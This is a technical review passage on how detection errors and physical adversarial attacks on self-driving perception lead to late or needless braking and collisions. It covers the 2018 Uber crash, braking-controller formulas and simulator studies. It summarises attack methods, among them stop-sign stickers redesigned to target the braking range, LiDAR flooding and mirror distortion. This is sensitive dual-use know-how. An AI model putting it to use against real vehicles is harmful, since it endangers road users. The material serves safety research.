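The system then delayed braking for another second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the system was supposed to verify the hazard while the operator had a chance to take over, but it gave her no warning. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

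Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, not the software, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

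The Board also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter the inattention that automation encourages. It attributed all three failures to a weak safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

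The system repeatedly changed its classification of a person pushing a bicycle at night, although there was no attack and it had reported no sensor failure. The crash is stronger evidence that such changes can make prediction fail in traffic than the nuScenes demonstration is, but it is one case involving development software from 2018.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. According to Uber, the new software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

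## How planners and brake controllers respond to wrong detections

Planners and brake controllers normally treat the object list as correct. When a detection error gets through fusion, tracking and prediction, the planner and brake controller apply the same rules to it as to a real object. Those rules determine whether and how much the error changes the vehicle's motion.

### What a planner does with the object list

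A planner compares each object's position or predicted path with the ego vehicle's planned path. A simple example is the *Object Collision Estimator* in Autoware.Auto, an older Autoware project, which takes the bounding boxes and the planned path, predicts collisions with stationary obstacles, and changes the path to avoid them. If an obstacle's box is missing, the estimator doesn't change the path to avoid it.

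The planner also needs the speed of moving objects. The ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, describes a module that calculates where the vehicle ahead would stop if it braked at a constant rate, then makes the ego vehicle stop a safe margin before that point. If the assumed rate is 3 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s would stop after 37.5 m. If a tracking error puts its speed at 12 m/s, the module calculates a stopping distance of 24 m, so the ego vehicle plans to stop 13.5 m too early.

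Other planners choose from a fixed set of trajectories. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that scores each trajectory by its worst object, such as the one it passes most closely. A phantom object beside the best trajectory can make this planner choose a different trajectory, and a missed object can make a blocked trajectory look clear.

Their main tests used a braking controller with an even simpler rule. It considers objects in a corridor 2.4 m wide and up to 80 m long, and calculates how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake to stop short of each one. For a stationary object at distance R and a speed v, the required deceleration is

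a = v² / (2R)

Only the largest value determines the vehicle's response. If it is below 1 m/s², the vehicle keeps its speed. From 1 m/s² it slows down, and from 3.5 m/s² it brakes hard.

At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs a deceleration of 1.25 m/s² to stop for a stationary car 40 m ahead, so it slows down. A phantom object 30 m ahead would require 1.7 m/s² and change nothing, because the vehicle is already slowing down. A phantom 12 m ahead would require 4.2 m/s² and cause hard braking. If the detector misses the real car, the vehicle keeps its speed unless another object requires it to slow down.

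Many detection errors have no effect on braking. Pham Cong and colleagues ran the same detector on camera images at a low and a higher resolution, then compared the controller's actions. The actions matched in 91% to 97% of frames, depending on the dataset, partly because most frames required no braking. When a cruder method was used to estimate distance and speed at the low resolution, the actions matched in only 79% to 93% of frames. The poorer estimates thus caused more of the wrong actions than the loss of resolution did.

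The remaining errors still affected braking. At the higher resolution, the controller braked in 52% to 82% of the episodes that required it, and only 34% to 71% of its braking episodes were necessary. In the CARLA simulator at the same resolution, it braked hard unnecessarily about four times per run and missed a necessary braking episode in about one run in three. These tests used a general-purpose image detector and a single camera, so a commercial vehicle with several sensors should do better.

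### How emergency braking and cruise control use distance and speed

Automatic emergency braking is a last check that runs alongside the planner. In ordinary cars, it often comes with a warning so the driver can brake first (Transport Canada, *How this technology works*). The simplest version brakes fully when the time to collision with the nearest object ahead falls below a threshold.

Autoware instead calculates a safe distance. According to Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, the module predicts the ego vehicle's path for the next 1.5 seconds and finds the closest obstacle on it. It can take obstacles from the object list, directly from the LiDAR points, or from both. For an obstacle moving in the same direction as the ego vehicle, the safe distance is

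d = v t + v² / (2a) − v_o² / (2a_o) + m

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, v_o is the obstacle's speed, a and a_o are their decelerations, t is the response time, and m is a margin. The defaults are t = 1 s, a = a_o = 3 m/s², and m = 2 m. If the obstacle is closer than d, the module signals an emergency stop.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s, 14 m apart. The safe distance is 12 m, so the module does not intervene. If the module estimates the other vehicle's speed as 8 m/s, the safe distance rises to 18 m and the ego vehicle makes an emergency stop. When the module uses LiDAR points, it estimates speed from how far the closest point has moved since the previous sweep. At ten sweeps per second, shifting that point by 20 cm causes an error of 2 m/s. The module uses the median of its recent speed estimates, so one wrong estimate has little effect, but a series of them changes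 the result.

Because the module uses the points directly, it can brake for a car that the neural network has missed. It cannot do so if the points are missing too, as they are when an attacker floods the LiDAR with false pulses. By default, the module counts as few as ten points close together as an obstacle if any of them is more than 10 cm above the ground, so false laser returns can also trigger braking.

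According to Autoware's documentation, detecting obstacles from farther away and braking harder prevents more collisions but may cause more unnecessary braking. NHTSA's rule on emergency braking in light vehicles also addresses unnecessary braking, with a procedure for testing false activation.

Adaptive cruise control works continuously instead of waiting for an emergency. It accelerates or brakes to keep a set gap to the vehicle ahead, typically in proportion to two quantities:

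acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) − k₂ × closing speed

The desired gap usually grows with speed. With a headway of 1.8 seconds, for example, it is 36 m at 20 m/s. The constants k₁ and k₂ determine how sharply the vehicle reacts to both real changes and errors.

These rules link each type of detection error to a typical effect. The gaps in the table are for a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with a headway of 1.8 seconds.

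| Error | What the controller calculates | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No obstacle, so no reason to brake | It brakes late, and cruise control may accelerate towards its set speed |
| Phantom object | A short time to collision | It brakes for nothing, and the vehicle behind may hit it |
| Distance 20% too long | A gap of 36 m when the real gap is 30 m | It follows too closely and brakes late |
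| Distance 20% too short | A gap of 36 m when the real gap is 45 m | It leaves too much space and brakes early |
| Flicker (the object appears and disappears) | A hazard in one frame and a clear road in the next | It repeatedly brakes and releases the brakes |

A false velocity from tracking can produce either late or needless braking, depending on its direction.

### What a late start costs

A missed object does most of its harm by delaying the brakes. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs

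v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33 m

to stop. If it should start braking 35 m from a stationary obstacle, it has less than 2 m to spare. During a delay τ it covers another 20τ metres at full speed, so it hits the obstacle at

v_impact = √(v² − 2a(35 − vτ))

| Delay | Distance left for braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 m | No impact |
| 0.1 s | 33 m | 2 m/s (7 km/h) |
| 0.2 s | 31 m | 5 m/s (19 km/h) |
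| 0.4 s | 27 m | 9 m/s (31 km/h) |
| 0.6 s | 23 m | 11 m/s (40 km/h) |
| 1.0 s | 15 m | 15 m/s (53 km/h) |

At ten frames per second, a detector that misses the obstacle for six frames turns a safe stop into an impact at 40 km/h. The first few missed frames add the most impact speed. Increasing the delay from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds adds about as much as increasing it from 0.6 to 1 second. Braking harder would not make up for a 0.6-second delay, because stopping within 23 m would then require a deceleration of 8.7 m/s², more than tyres can achieve on asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.75.

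A time-to-collision trigger may be too late even with perfect detection. If the brakes come on T seconds before the collision, the vehicle has vT metres to lose its closing speed, and it needs v²/(2a). It therefore avoids the impact only if

v ≤ 2aT

If emergency braking triggers at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds and decelerates the vehicle at 6 m/s², the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop before a stationary obstacle is 14.4 m/s, or 52 km/h. At 20 m/s, braking starts 24 m from the obstacle and the vehicle hits it at 10.6 m/s. A further delay of 0.6 seconds halves the speed limit for stopping in time to 7.2 m/s. The planner or cruise control therefore has to handle most situations earlier and more gently, leaving emergency braking for those they miss. If all of them rely on the same detector, a missed object delays them all.

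### Errors injected into a simulated LiDAR pipeline

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, measured these effects in a driving simulator. A voxel-based LiDAR detector and a simple tracker supplied the object data. Emergency braking came on when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and adaptive cruise control kept a headway of at least 1.8 seconds. The six scenarios included highway following, stop-and-go traffic, vehicles cutting in and a parked vehicle partly blocking the lane. Ganiuly and colleagues ran each scenario 120 times with normal perception, then repeated the scenarios with errors added to the detector's output, without simulating the attacks that might cause such errors.

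Missed objects had the most serious effects. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the data for more than 0.4 seconds on the highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard assessment, so the effect outlasted the gap in the data. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the ego vehicle came within 1 m of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

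Phantom detections triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In nearly three quarters of these cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. At ten frames per second that is at most three frames, and the tracker AB3DMOT would normally not have started a track by then. The rate is therefore high partly because the pipeline passes on very brief errors. After the needless braking, the headway fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of the affected runs, which raises the risk of a rear-end crash.

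Overestimating distance by 20% delayed highway braking by half a second on average. The emergency trigger alone can't explain all of this delay. At a constant closing speed, the error makes the trigger fire 1.0 instead of 1.2 seconds before collision, a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the tracker calculates speed from the same wrong distances, the speed is also 20% too high and the two errors cancel out. The rest of the delay may come from cruise control, which depends on the distance itself. Underestimating distance made emergency braking 46.2% more frequent.

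When detections alternated between frames, the vehicle switched repeatedly between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% when another vehicle cut in. This happened even when each error was small. Near a threshold, a slight change is enough to switch the brakes on or off.

The results with normal perception are hard to reconcile with the description of the controller. The lowest time to collision in any run was 1.6 seconds, so a trigger set at 1.2 seconds should never have fired. Yet emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of runs. Noise could have pushed the controller's estimate below 1.2 seconds, but Ganiuly and colleagues report that the braking occurred only for real hazards. They also give a maximum deceleration of 6.0 m/s² for normal emergency braking, but report that 4.8% of normal cases exceeded 6.5 m/s².

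These contradictions make the exact percentages unreliable. The directions of the effects are more credible because they follow from the controllers' rules. The controllers were deliberately simple, so a production system with better tracking or a second sensor could have very different failure rates.

### How much braking real detection errors call for

Injected errors are as severe as the researcher makes them. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, started instead from errors that three detection and tracking systems made on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another dataset of recorded drives. For every phantom, they calculated the deceleration the ego vehicle would need to avoid hitting it:

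a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv × t))

Δv is the closing speed, R is the distance and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For missed objects, they used a similar calculation that also includes the object's own acceleration, and rated each miss by the highest deceleration it required at any moment. For a phantom, they multiplied the average deceleration by how long the phantom lasted, which gives the speed the vehicle would lose by braking unnecessarily.

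In one nuScenes recording, AB3DMOT tracked a phantom object 20 to 25 m ahead for 19 seconds while the ego vehicle was travelling at about 8 m/s. Avoiding the phantom never required braking at more than 1.6 m/s², which is ordinary, but over the 19 seconds the speed loss added up to 7.2 m/s, almost the vehicle's entire speed. In an Argoverse 2 recording, BEVFusion missed a car in the ego vehicle's own lane for about 16 seconds. Avoiding that car required braking at 2.4 m/s² at most, and the required deceleration fell to zero as both vehicles slowed to a stop. The human driver of the recording car could see the car ahead, but an automated vehicle relying on BEVFusion might not have slowed down, and the required deceleration would then have kept rising.

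Kaul and colleagues set the threshold for a critical error at 4 m/s² for missed objects and 2.5 m/s of lost speed for phantoms. Between 65% and 93% of errors were below these limits. The share of harmless errors is probably higher, because they ignored lanes and counted any object that could conceivably reach the ego vehicle. About 90% of the missed nuScenes cars they rated critical were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side.

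The calculated losses are useful for ranking errors but do not predict what a vehicle would do. One phantom in nuScenes had a calculated loss of 200 m/s, several times the speed of any car on the road. This can happen because the recorded vehicle never reacts to the phantom, so the calculation counts the same braking again in each frame. A real vehicle would slow down and then need less braking.

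### Testing a controller with statistical errors

To find out how a controller reacts over time, researchers need errors that affect a vehicle as it drives. Simulating every laser pulse and camera pixel is slow, and the results depend on how realistic the simulated sensors are. A perception error model skips the sensors and the detector. It starts with the true state of the world W, adds a random error ε, and gives the result to the controller:

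perceived world = W + ε

The errors should have the same statistics as those of a real detector, including how long they last.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to study adaptive cruise control. The model switches randomly between "detected" and "missed" states as a Markov chain, so the chance of a switch depends only on the current state, not on how long it has lasted. While the vehicle ahead is detected, the controller receives the gap and the speed difference with a little noise. During a miss, it receives only the speed difference, with more noise.

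The switching rates determine how much of the time the detector misses the vehicle. In the easier setting, the model switches from detecting the vehicle to missing it at a rate of 0.5 per second, and back at a rate of 4 per second. A detection therefore lasts two seconds on average and a miss lasts a quarter of a second, so the detector misses the vehicle 11% of the time. In the harder setting, misses last just as long on average, but the rate of switching into them is six times as high, so the detector misses the vehicle 43% of the time.

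Yan and colleagues compared four controllers in 500 simulated runs each. Three were common types: the intelligent driver model (a standard formula for how drivers follow one another), a rule-based controller and a learning-based one. They designed the fourth using the known switching rates. The ego vehicle had to settle 5 m behind a vehicle that was initially travelling at 5 m/s. All four managed this in the easier setting, even when the vehicle ahead kept changing speed, although the gap varied more with some than with others. In the harder setting, only the new controller kept a stable distance, while the three common controllers failed to hold the gap, with collisions after about four and seven seconds.

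While the new controller detects the vehicle ahead, it brakes by 2.6 m/s² for every metre the gap is too small, plus 1.8 m/s² for every m/s of closing speed. During a miss, it ignores the gap and adjusts speed only to match the other vehicle's.

To prove that a controller is stable, Yan and colleagues look for a matrix P_i for each state i that satisfies

A_iᵀP_i + P_iA_i + Σ_j q_ij P_j < 0

The matrix A_i describes how the errors in gap and speed develop in state i, and q_ij is the rate of switching from state i to state j. P_i combines these errors into one number, a weighted sum of their squares. The first two terms give the change in this number while the state lasts, and the summation adds the effect of switching. If the expression is negative for both states, the errors shrink on average until only the effect of the noise remains. A controller that cannot correct the gap during a miss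 can still meet this condition if detections return soon enough.

The proof limits the average squared error, so it does not rule out a rare collision. It also depends on knowing the switching rates, which change with weather and light, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. A more serious limitation is that the model makes long misses very unlikely. At a switching rate of 4 per second, only 2% (e⁻⁴) of misses last longer than one second, and a 16-second miss like the one in the Argoverse 2 recording would almost never occur. Fog, dirt or a sustained attack causes such long misses, so the results apply to a detector that drops objects often but briefly.

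### False data at a crossing

Nascimento and colleagues also added errors between perception and control, but theirs included phantom objects. Some perception error models cannot produce phantoms because they only alter real objects. The controller had to cross a one-way street on which five vehicles with right of way were approaching at up to 54 km/h. It predicted when each vehicle would occupy the intersection, looked for gaps between them, and adjusted its speed to arrive in the middle of the nearest gap it could reach.

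Without added errors, roughly 1% of runs ended in a collision. The table shows the factor by which each error multiplied the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without one).

| Error | Factor |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 |
| Blind region | 4.9 |
| Angular error | 2.5 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 |
| Delay | 1.8 |
| Linear drift | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The effect depended strongly on where the error was. Missing or inventing the first vehicle in the row multiplied the odds by 6.1, but the same errors with the third vehicle reduced them to about a quarter. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while rotating them to the left made no significant difference. These effects would differ at another intersection, because the traffic here came from only one side. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect,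 but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

These factors understate how dangerous an error is when it occurs. In half of the experimental conditions, each run had a 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% chance of containing a permanent error, determined once at the start. On average, only 18% of these runs contained an error, yet the odds of a collision for the whole group were 3.9 times as high as normal. If the runs without an error crashed at the normal rate, roughly one in five or six of those with an error must have ended in a collision.

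The same calculation casts doubt on Nascimento and colleagues' report that permanent errors reduced the smallest distance between vehicles by an average of 1.73 m, from a normal value of 8.62 m. If only 18% of the runs contained an error, the distance in each of those runs would have had to shrink by about 9.5 m, more than the entire distance. The runs without an error must therefore also have differed from the normal ones, for a reason unrelated to false data. This weakens the finding that linear drift brought vehicles closer together. The collision results do not have this problem, because the odds of a collision were no higher than normal when the probability of an error was 1% or 5%, and rose steadily to 8.5 times normal at 50%.

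## How often detection errors end in collisions in tests of the whole system

Most studies of attacks on detection report component-level results, which count the frames in which the detector fails. System-level results measure what the vehicle does, such as hitting an object or driving over a stop line. They usually require a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. In studies that measured both, the detector's failure rate has poorly predicted the vehicle's behaviour.

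### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the vehicle

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of published attacks in a complete driving system, reported in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They chose attacks that hide stop signs from the detector, then the most studied kind, and used printed stickers, each designed with one of three published methods (RP₂, SIB and FTE). They attacked four detectors (YOLO v2, v3 and v5, and Faster R-CNN), all of which find objects in 2D images without estimating their position in 3D.

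The team printed full-size signs and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, from the viewing angle of a car in the lane, to measure the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly dropped detections to match the measured rates. The car used a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo, and standard speed and steering controllers. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

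The attacks' success rates against the detectors were 71% for RP₂ on YOLO v2, 53% for both SIB and FTE on YOLO v3, 41% for FTE on YOLO v5, and 5% for SIB on Faster R-CNN. None of these attacks made the car drive over the stop line.

The way the team calculated the success rates explains part of this. Each rate is a simple average over the nine distance ranges, but YOLO v2 never detected an ordinary stop sign more than 20 m away. RP₂ therefore counts as almost completely successful in five ranges where YOLO v2 missed the sign even without the sticker. By the same calculation, a sign with no sticker would have a success rate of 66%. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLO v2 detected the sign slightly more often with the sticker than without it.

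The attacks were also weak at the distances that matter for stopping. From 30 mph, the simulated car needs about 15 m to stop, so an attack has to erase the sign's track before the car gets that close. But with the SIB sticker, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m. Under Apollo's settings, the tracker deletes a track after six missed frames in a row. If each frame independently has a 10% chance of a miss, the chance of missing six given frames is one in a million.

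The simulation treated frames as independent. Misses on a real road tend to cluster, so it may have underestimated the attacks.

### An attack designed for the whole system

Wang and colleagues then changed the design of the stickers. Earlier attacks optimised a sticker over a range of sign sizes in the image and gave every size equal weight, but an approaching car does not see every size equally often. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. At a constant speed v and with η frames per second, the number of frames recorded per pixel of sign width is

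dF/ds = η f L / (v s²)

The new design therefore counts a sign about 40 pixels wide four times as much as one about 80 pixels wide. It also covers only the critical range, from the farthest distance at which the detector can find the sign to the distance at which the car must brake, since hiding the sign any closer makes no difference.

The table gives results before and after both changes. It leaves out speeds at which the simulated car failed to stop even for an ordinary sign.

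| Attack and detector | Success over all distances | Success in the critical range | Runs in which the car crossed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 25 mph: 0 → 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 25 mph: 0 → 40%; 30 mph: 0 → 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 25 mph: 0 → 10% (after a further adjustment); 30 mph: 0 → 80%; 35 mph: 0 → 100% |

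The success rate over all distances can barely change even when an attack becomes much more dangerous. When the team changed only how RP₂ weights sign sizes, that rate rose from 71% to 74%, while violations at 25 mph rose from 0% to 90%.

The original result of zero violations also depended on hard braking. When the car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the unmodified FTE attack caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs at 35 mph, depending on the tracker's settings. With the gentler braking, the car needs 36 m to stop instead of 20 m, and at 36 m FTE hid the sign from YOLO v5 in every frame.

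An older attack on pedestrian detection, which uses a pattern printed on a T-shirt, did cause simulated collisions. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. The team gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the shirt may not have caused all of these collisions.

The finding that published attacks have no effect on the vehicle therefore applies to stop-sign attacks on a car that brakes hard. All the attacks were white-box, and the simulated car had no LiDAR or other sensor to check the camera's detections against.

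### Tests on production cars

Some of the same researchers later tested hiding attacks on four commercially available car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They did not know which networks the cars used, so they designed the stickers on public detectors and hoped that they would also work on the cars. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public detector and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

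One likely reason is that these cars remember signs. Once the camera has detected a sign, the car keeps it in memory until it has passed the sign's location, however long that takes. A tracker typically forgets an object within three seconds. Suppose the camera has n independent chances to detect the sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p. Then

P(real sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

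With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the real sign stays hidden only 12% of the time, but a false sign appears almost every time. Remembering detected signs therefore protects the car against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to false ones. When Wang, Xie and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even in white-box tests.

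A car can remember a stop sign because the sign stays in place, but it can't rely on memory in the same way for pedestrians or other vehicles. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well production cars resist attacks that hide moving objects.

### Tests with 3D detectors

Research before the stop-sign study had already found evidence that attacks can affect detection and driving safety to different degrees. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Zhang, Lou and colleagues attacked two stereo-camera 3D detectors, Stereo R-CNN and DSGN. They passed the resulting boxes to a planner and checked whether its trajectory would hit anything in the recorded KITTI scene. Small changes to every pixel sharply reduced the detectors' precision but made driving only slightly less safe. Patches reduced precision mildly but made driving much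 less safe, according to *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022).

The changes to every pixel mostly produced phantom objects at the roadside, which count as detection errors but do not block the vehicle's path. The planned trajectory did not affect what the cameras recorded next, so this was not a closed-loop test.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a closed-loop test in CARLA with PointPillars, the tracker AB3DMOT, a learned predictor and adaptive cruise control. False data came from another vehicle that shared its sensor data with the ego vehicle, and the attacker limited the position error to half a metre. Shifting a car's apparent position from the next lane into the ego vehicle's lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads. In another scenario, a stopped vehicle slightly blocked the lane, and shifting its apparent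 position out of the lane suppressed braking and caused a collision. Nobody interfered with the ego vehicle's own sensors, so the test shows how far a small error can spread through the driving system, but not how easily someone at the roadside could cause such an error.

Other tests show that a perception error can affect braking or steering, but they don't establish how often this happens. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) delayed the LiDAR data of a simulated vehicle running Autoware. In one scenario the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for an object that was no longer there. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested a real Kia Soul running an older version of Autoware with CenterPoint as its detector. Mirrors placed in the scene distorted the LiDAR data enough to cause unsafe planning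 and control.

### Why so many detection errors have no effect

Driving software of the kind used in production is designed to remove some errors. For example, Apollo uses smoothing and switches between prediction methods, and Autoware filters speed estimates. An attack tuned on single images has to work despite these steps, which its designer usually hasn't considered.

Other errors reach the planner but matter only in particular scenes. In their graphs of how errors spread, Zhang and colleagues mark a step as scenario-dependent if it requires a certain road layout or a certain movement by the ego vehicle. For example, a phantom car in the left lane can stop the ego vehicle from overtaking, but has no effect if the ego vehicle is staying in its lane. A success rate measured on randomly chosen images averages over both situations.

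### Two detectors with the same AP and different risks

Average precision has a similar weakness, because it counts every object of a class equally. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary car 20 m ahead in its lane, and three more cars are parked in a side street 50 m away. Detector A finds the three parked cars but misses the one ahead. Detector B finds the car ahead and two of the parked ones. Neither reports any false detections, so both have a precision of 1 up to a recall of three quarters, and an AP of 0.75. The vehicle avoids a collision with detector B, but with detector A it will hit the car ahead in two seconds unless another part of the system intervenes.

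Among real detectors, too, more phantom cars do not always mean more needless braking. On nuScenes, Kaul and colleagues counted 40,172 phantom cars for CenterPoint and 36,239 for a system based on AB3DMOT. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, and the speed a vehicle would lose by braking for all of them added up to 60,242 m/s, compared with 39,955 m/s for CenterPoint. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms, 3,440, but missed the most cars. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint had both more phantoms and more needless braking than AB3DMOT, so the ranking by needless braking depends on the dataset. It could also change with the minimum confidence score, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.1 for every detector.

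Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) compared nine detectors on nuScenes and found that in several settings, the detectors at the top of the official ranking were not the best choice for safety. They give each object a weight, which *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes as a combination of three scores based on the object's distance, whether it is on a collision course, and its time to collision. Weighted recall is the total weight of the objects the detector finds divided by the total weight of all objects. If the car ahead in the example has a weight of 1 and each parked car 0.1, detector A has a weighted recall of 0.3 / 1.3 = 23% and detector B has 1.2 / 1.3 = 92%.

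### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, avoid having to choose such weights by measuring how much a detector's errors change the vehicle's plan. They trained a network on the recorded movements of cars in nuScenes. The network takes a map and the objects present over the past two seconds, and predicts where the ego vehicle will be over roughly the next four seconds. It gives each 30 cm square of ground a probability that the vehicle will be there at each future moment.

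The network makes one prediction from the true objects and another from the detector's objects. The score, called planning KL-divergence or PKL, is the difference between them:

PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o\*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | A(s)) )

Here x_{t+Δ} is the ego vehicle's position at a time Δ after the present moment t, o\* stands for the true objects, and A(s) for the objects that detector A finds in the sensor data s. The function D_KL measures how far a probability distribution Q is from another distribution P:

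D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

A perfect detector has a PKL of zero. Suppose the planner considers only two possible positions, one for driving on and one for stopping, and assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when given the true objects. A phantom directly ahead reverses these probabilities, so the PKL is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76. A phantom 30 m behind the vehicle might change them only to 0.88 and 0.12, for a PKL of 0.002. Philion and colleagues point out that mAP penalises the two phantoms about equally.

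People in an online survey also judged which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, in scenes where PKL and the nuScenes detection score disagreed. Of the 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL. Some respondents' comments suggested that they had not fully understood what a missed or phantom object was.

PKL measures how much the plan changes, not whether the change is dangerous. In the example, a missed car that turns a plan to stop into a plan to drive on also scores 1.76, although it could cause a serious crash rather than needless braking. The score also depends on the planner. The planner Philion and colleagues used was off by 1.27 m on average, even when given the true objects. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner.

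### Deciding which objects a detector must not miss

Criticality metrics use physical quantities such as distance and speed, without needing a planner, to determine whether the vehicle has to detect an object to stay safe. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 159 simulated accidents by checking in each frame whether the metric marked as critical the vehicle that the ego vehicle was about to hit.

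Time to collision performed poorly. With a threshold of 4 seconds, it marked the other vehicle at some point in 98% of the accidents, but in only 35% of the frames. It accounts only for the current closing speed. If a car is 5 m ahead and travelling at the same speed as the ego vehicle, the time to collision is infinite, yet the ego vehicle must detect the car in case it brakes.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances, marked the other vehicle in 17% to 19% of frames. That rose to 36% to 38% when Gamerdinger and colleagues also applied the formulas from the other vehicle's point of view. SACRED, a set of distance rules for motorways, marked it in 98% of frames, and in 100% when combined with "time to accident", a metric that estimates the time left when a driver starts to evade.

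These high rates are weak evidence for the metrics because the test covered only the vehicles involved in the collisions. A metric that marked every object as critical would also score 100%. SACRED comes close to this, since it removed only about 10% of vehicles from consideration in its developers' own tests. Such a metric would barely distinguish detector A from detector B.

Newer work refines these metrics. *EPSM* (2025) combines several of them with estimates of crash severity and also accounts for lane-detection errors, but warns that a good score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a dataset whose labels account for how different types of road user move.

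### Driving models without a separate object list

Object-based metrics cannot assess an end-to-end model that produces no object list. Researchers have to let the model drive and record what happens.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in CARLA on two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, which both combine camera and LiDAR data. The attacks altered only the camera images and used no knowledge of the models. One imitated the blur that sound waves can cause. Another added faint patterns that make detectors report phantom objects, and a third imitated electromagnetic interference, which produces coloured strips in the image.

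CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A model that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The table shows the driving scores for blur and for the stronger versions of the other two attacks. At 20 frames per second, an attack on every 11th frame occurs about twice a second.

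| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 74 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Phantom patterns | Every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
| Phantom patterns | Every 4th | 22 | 35 |
| Phantom patterns | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Interference | Every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Interference | Every 4th | 100 | 13 |
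| Interference | Every 11th | 22 | 100 |

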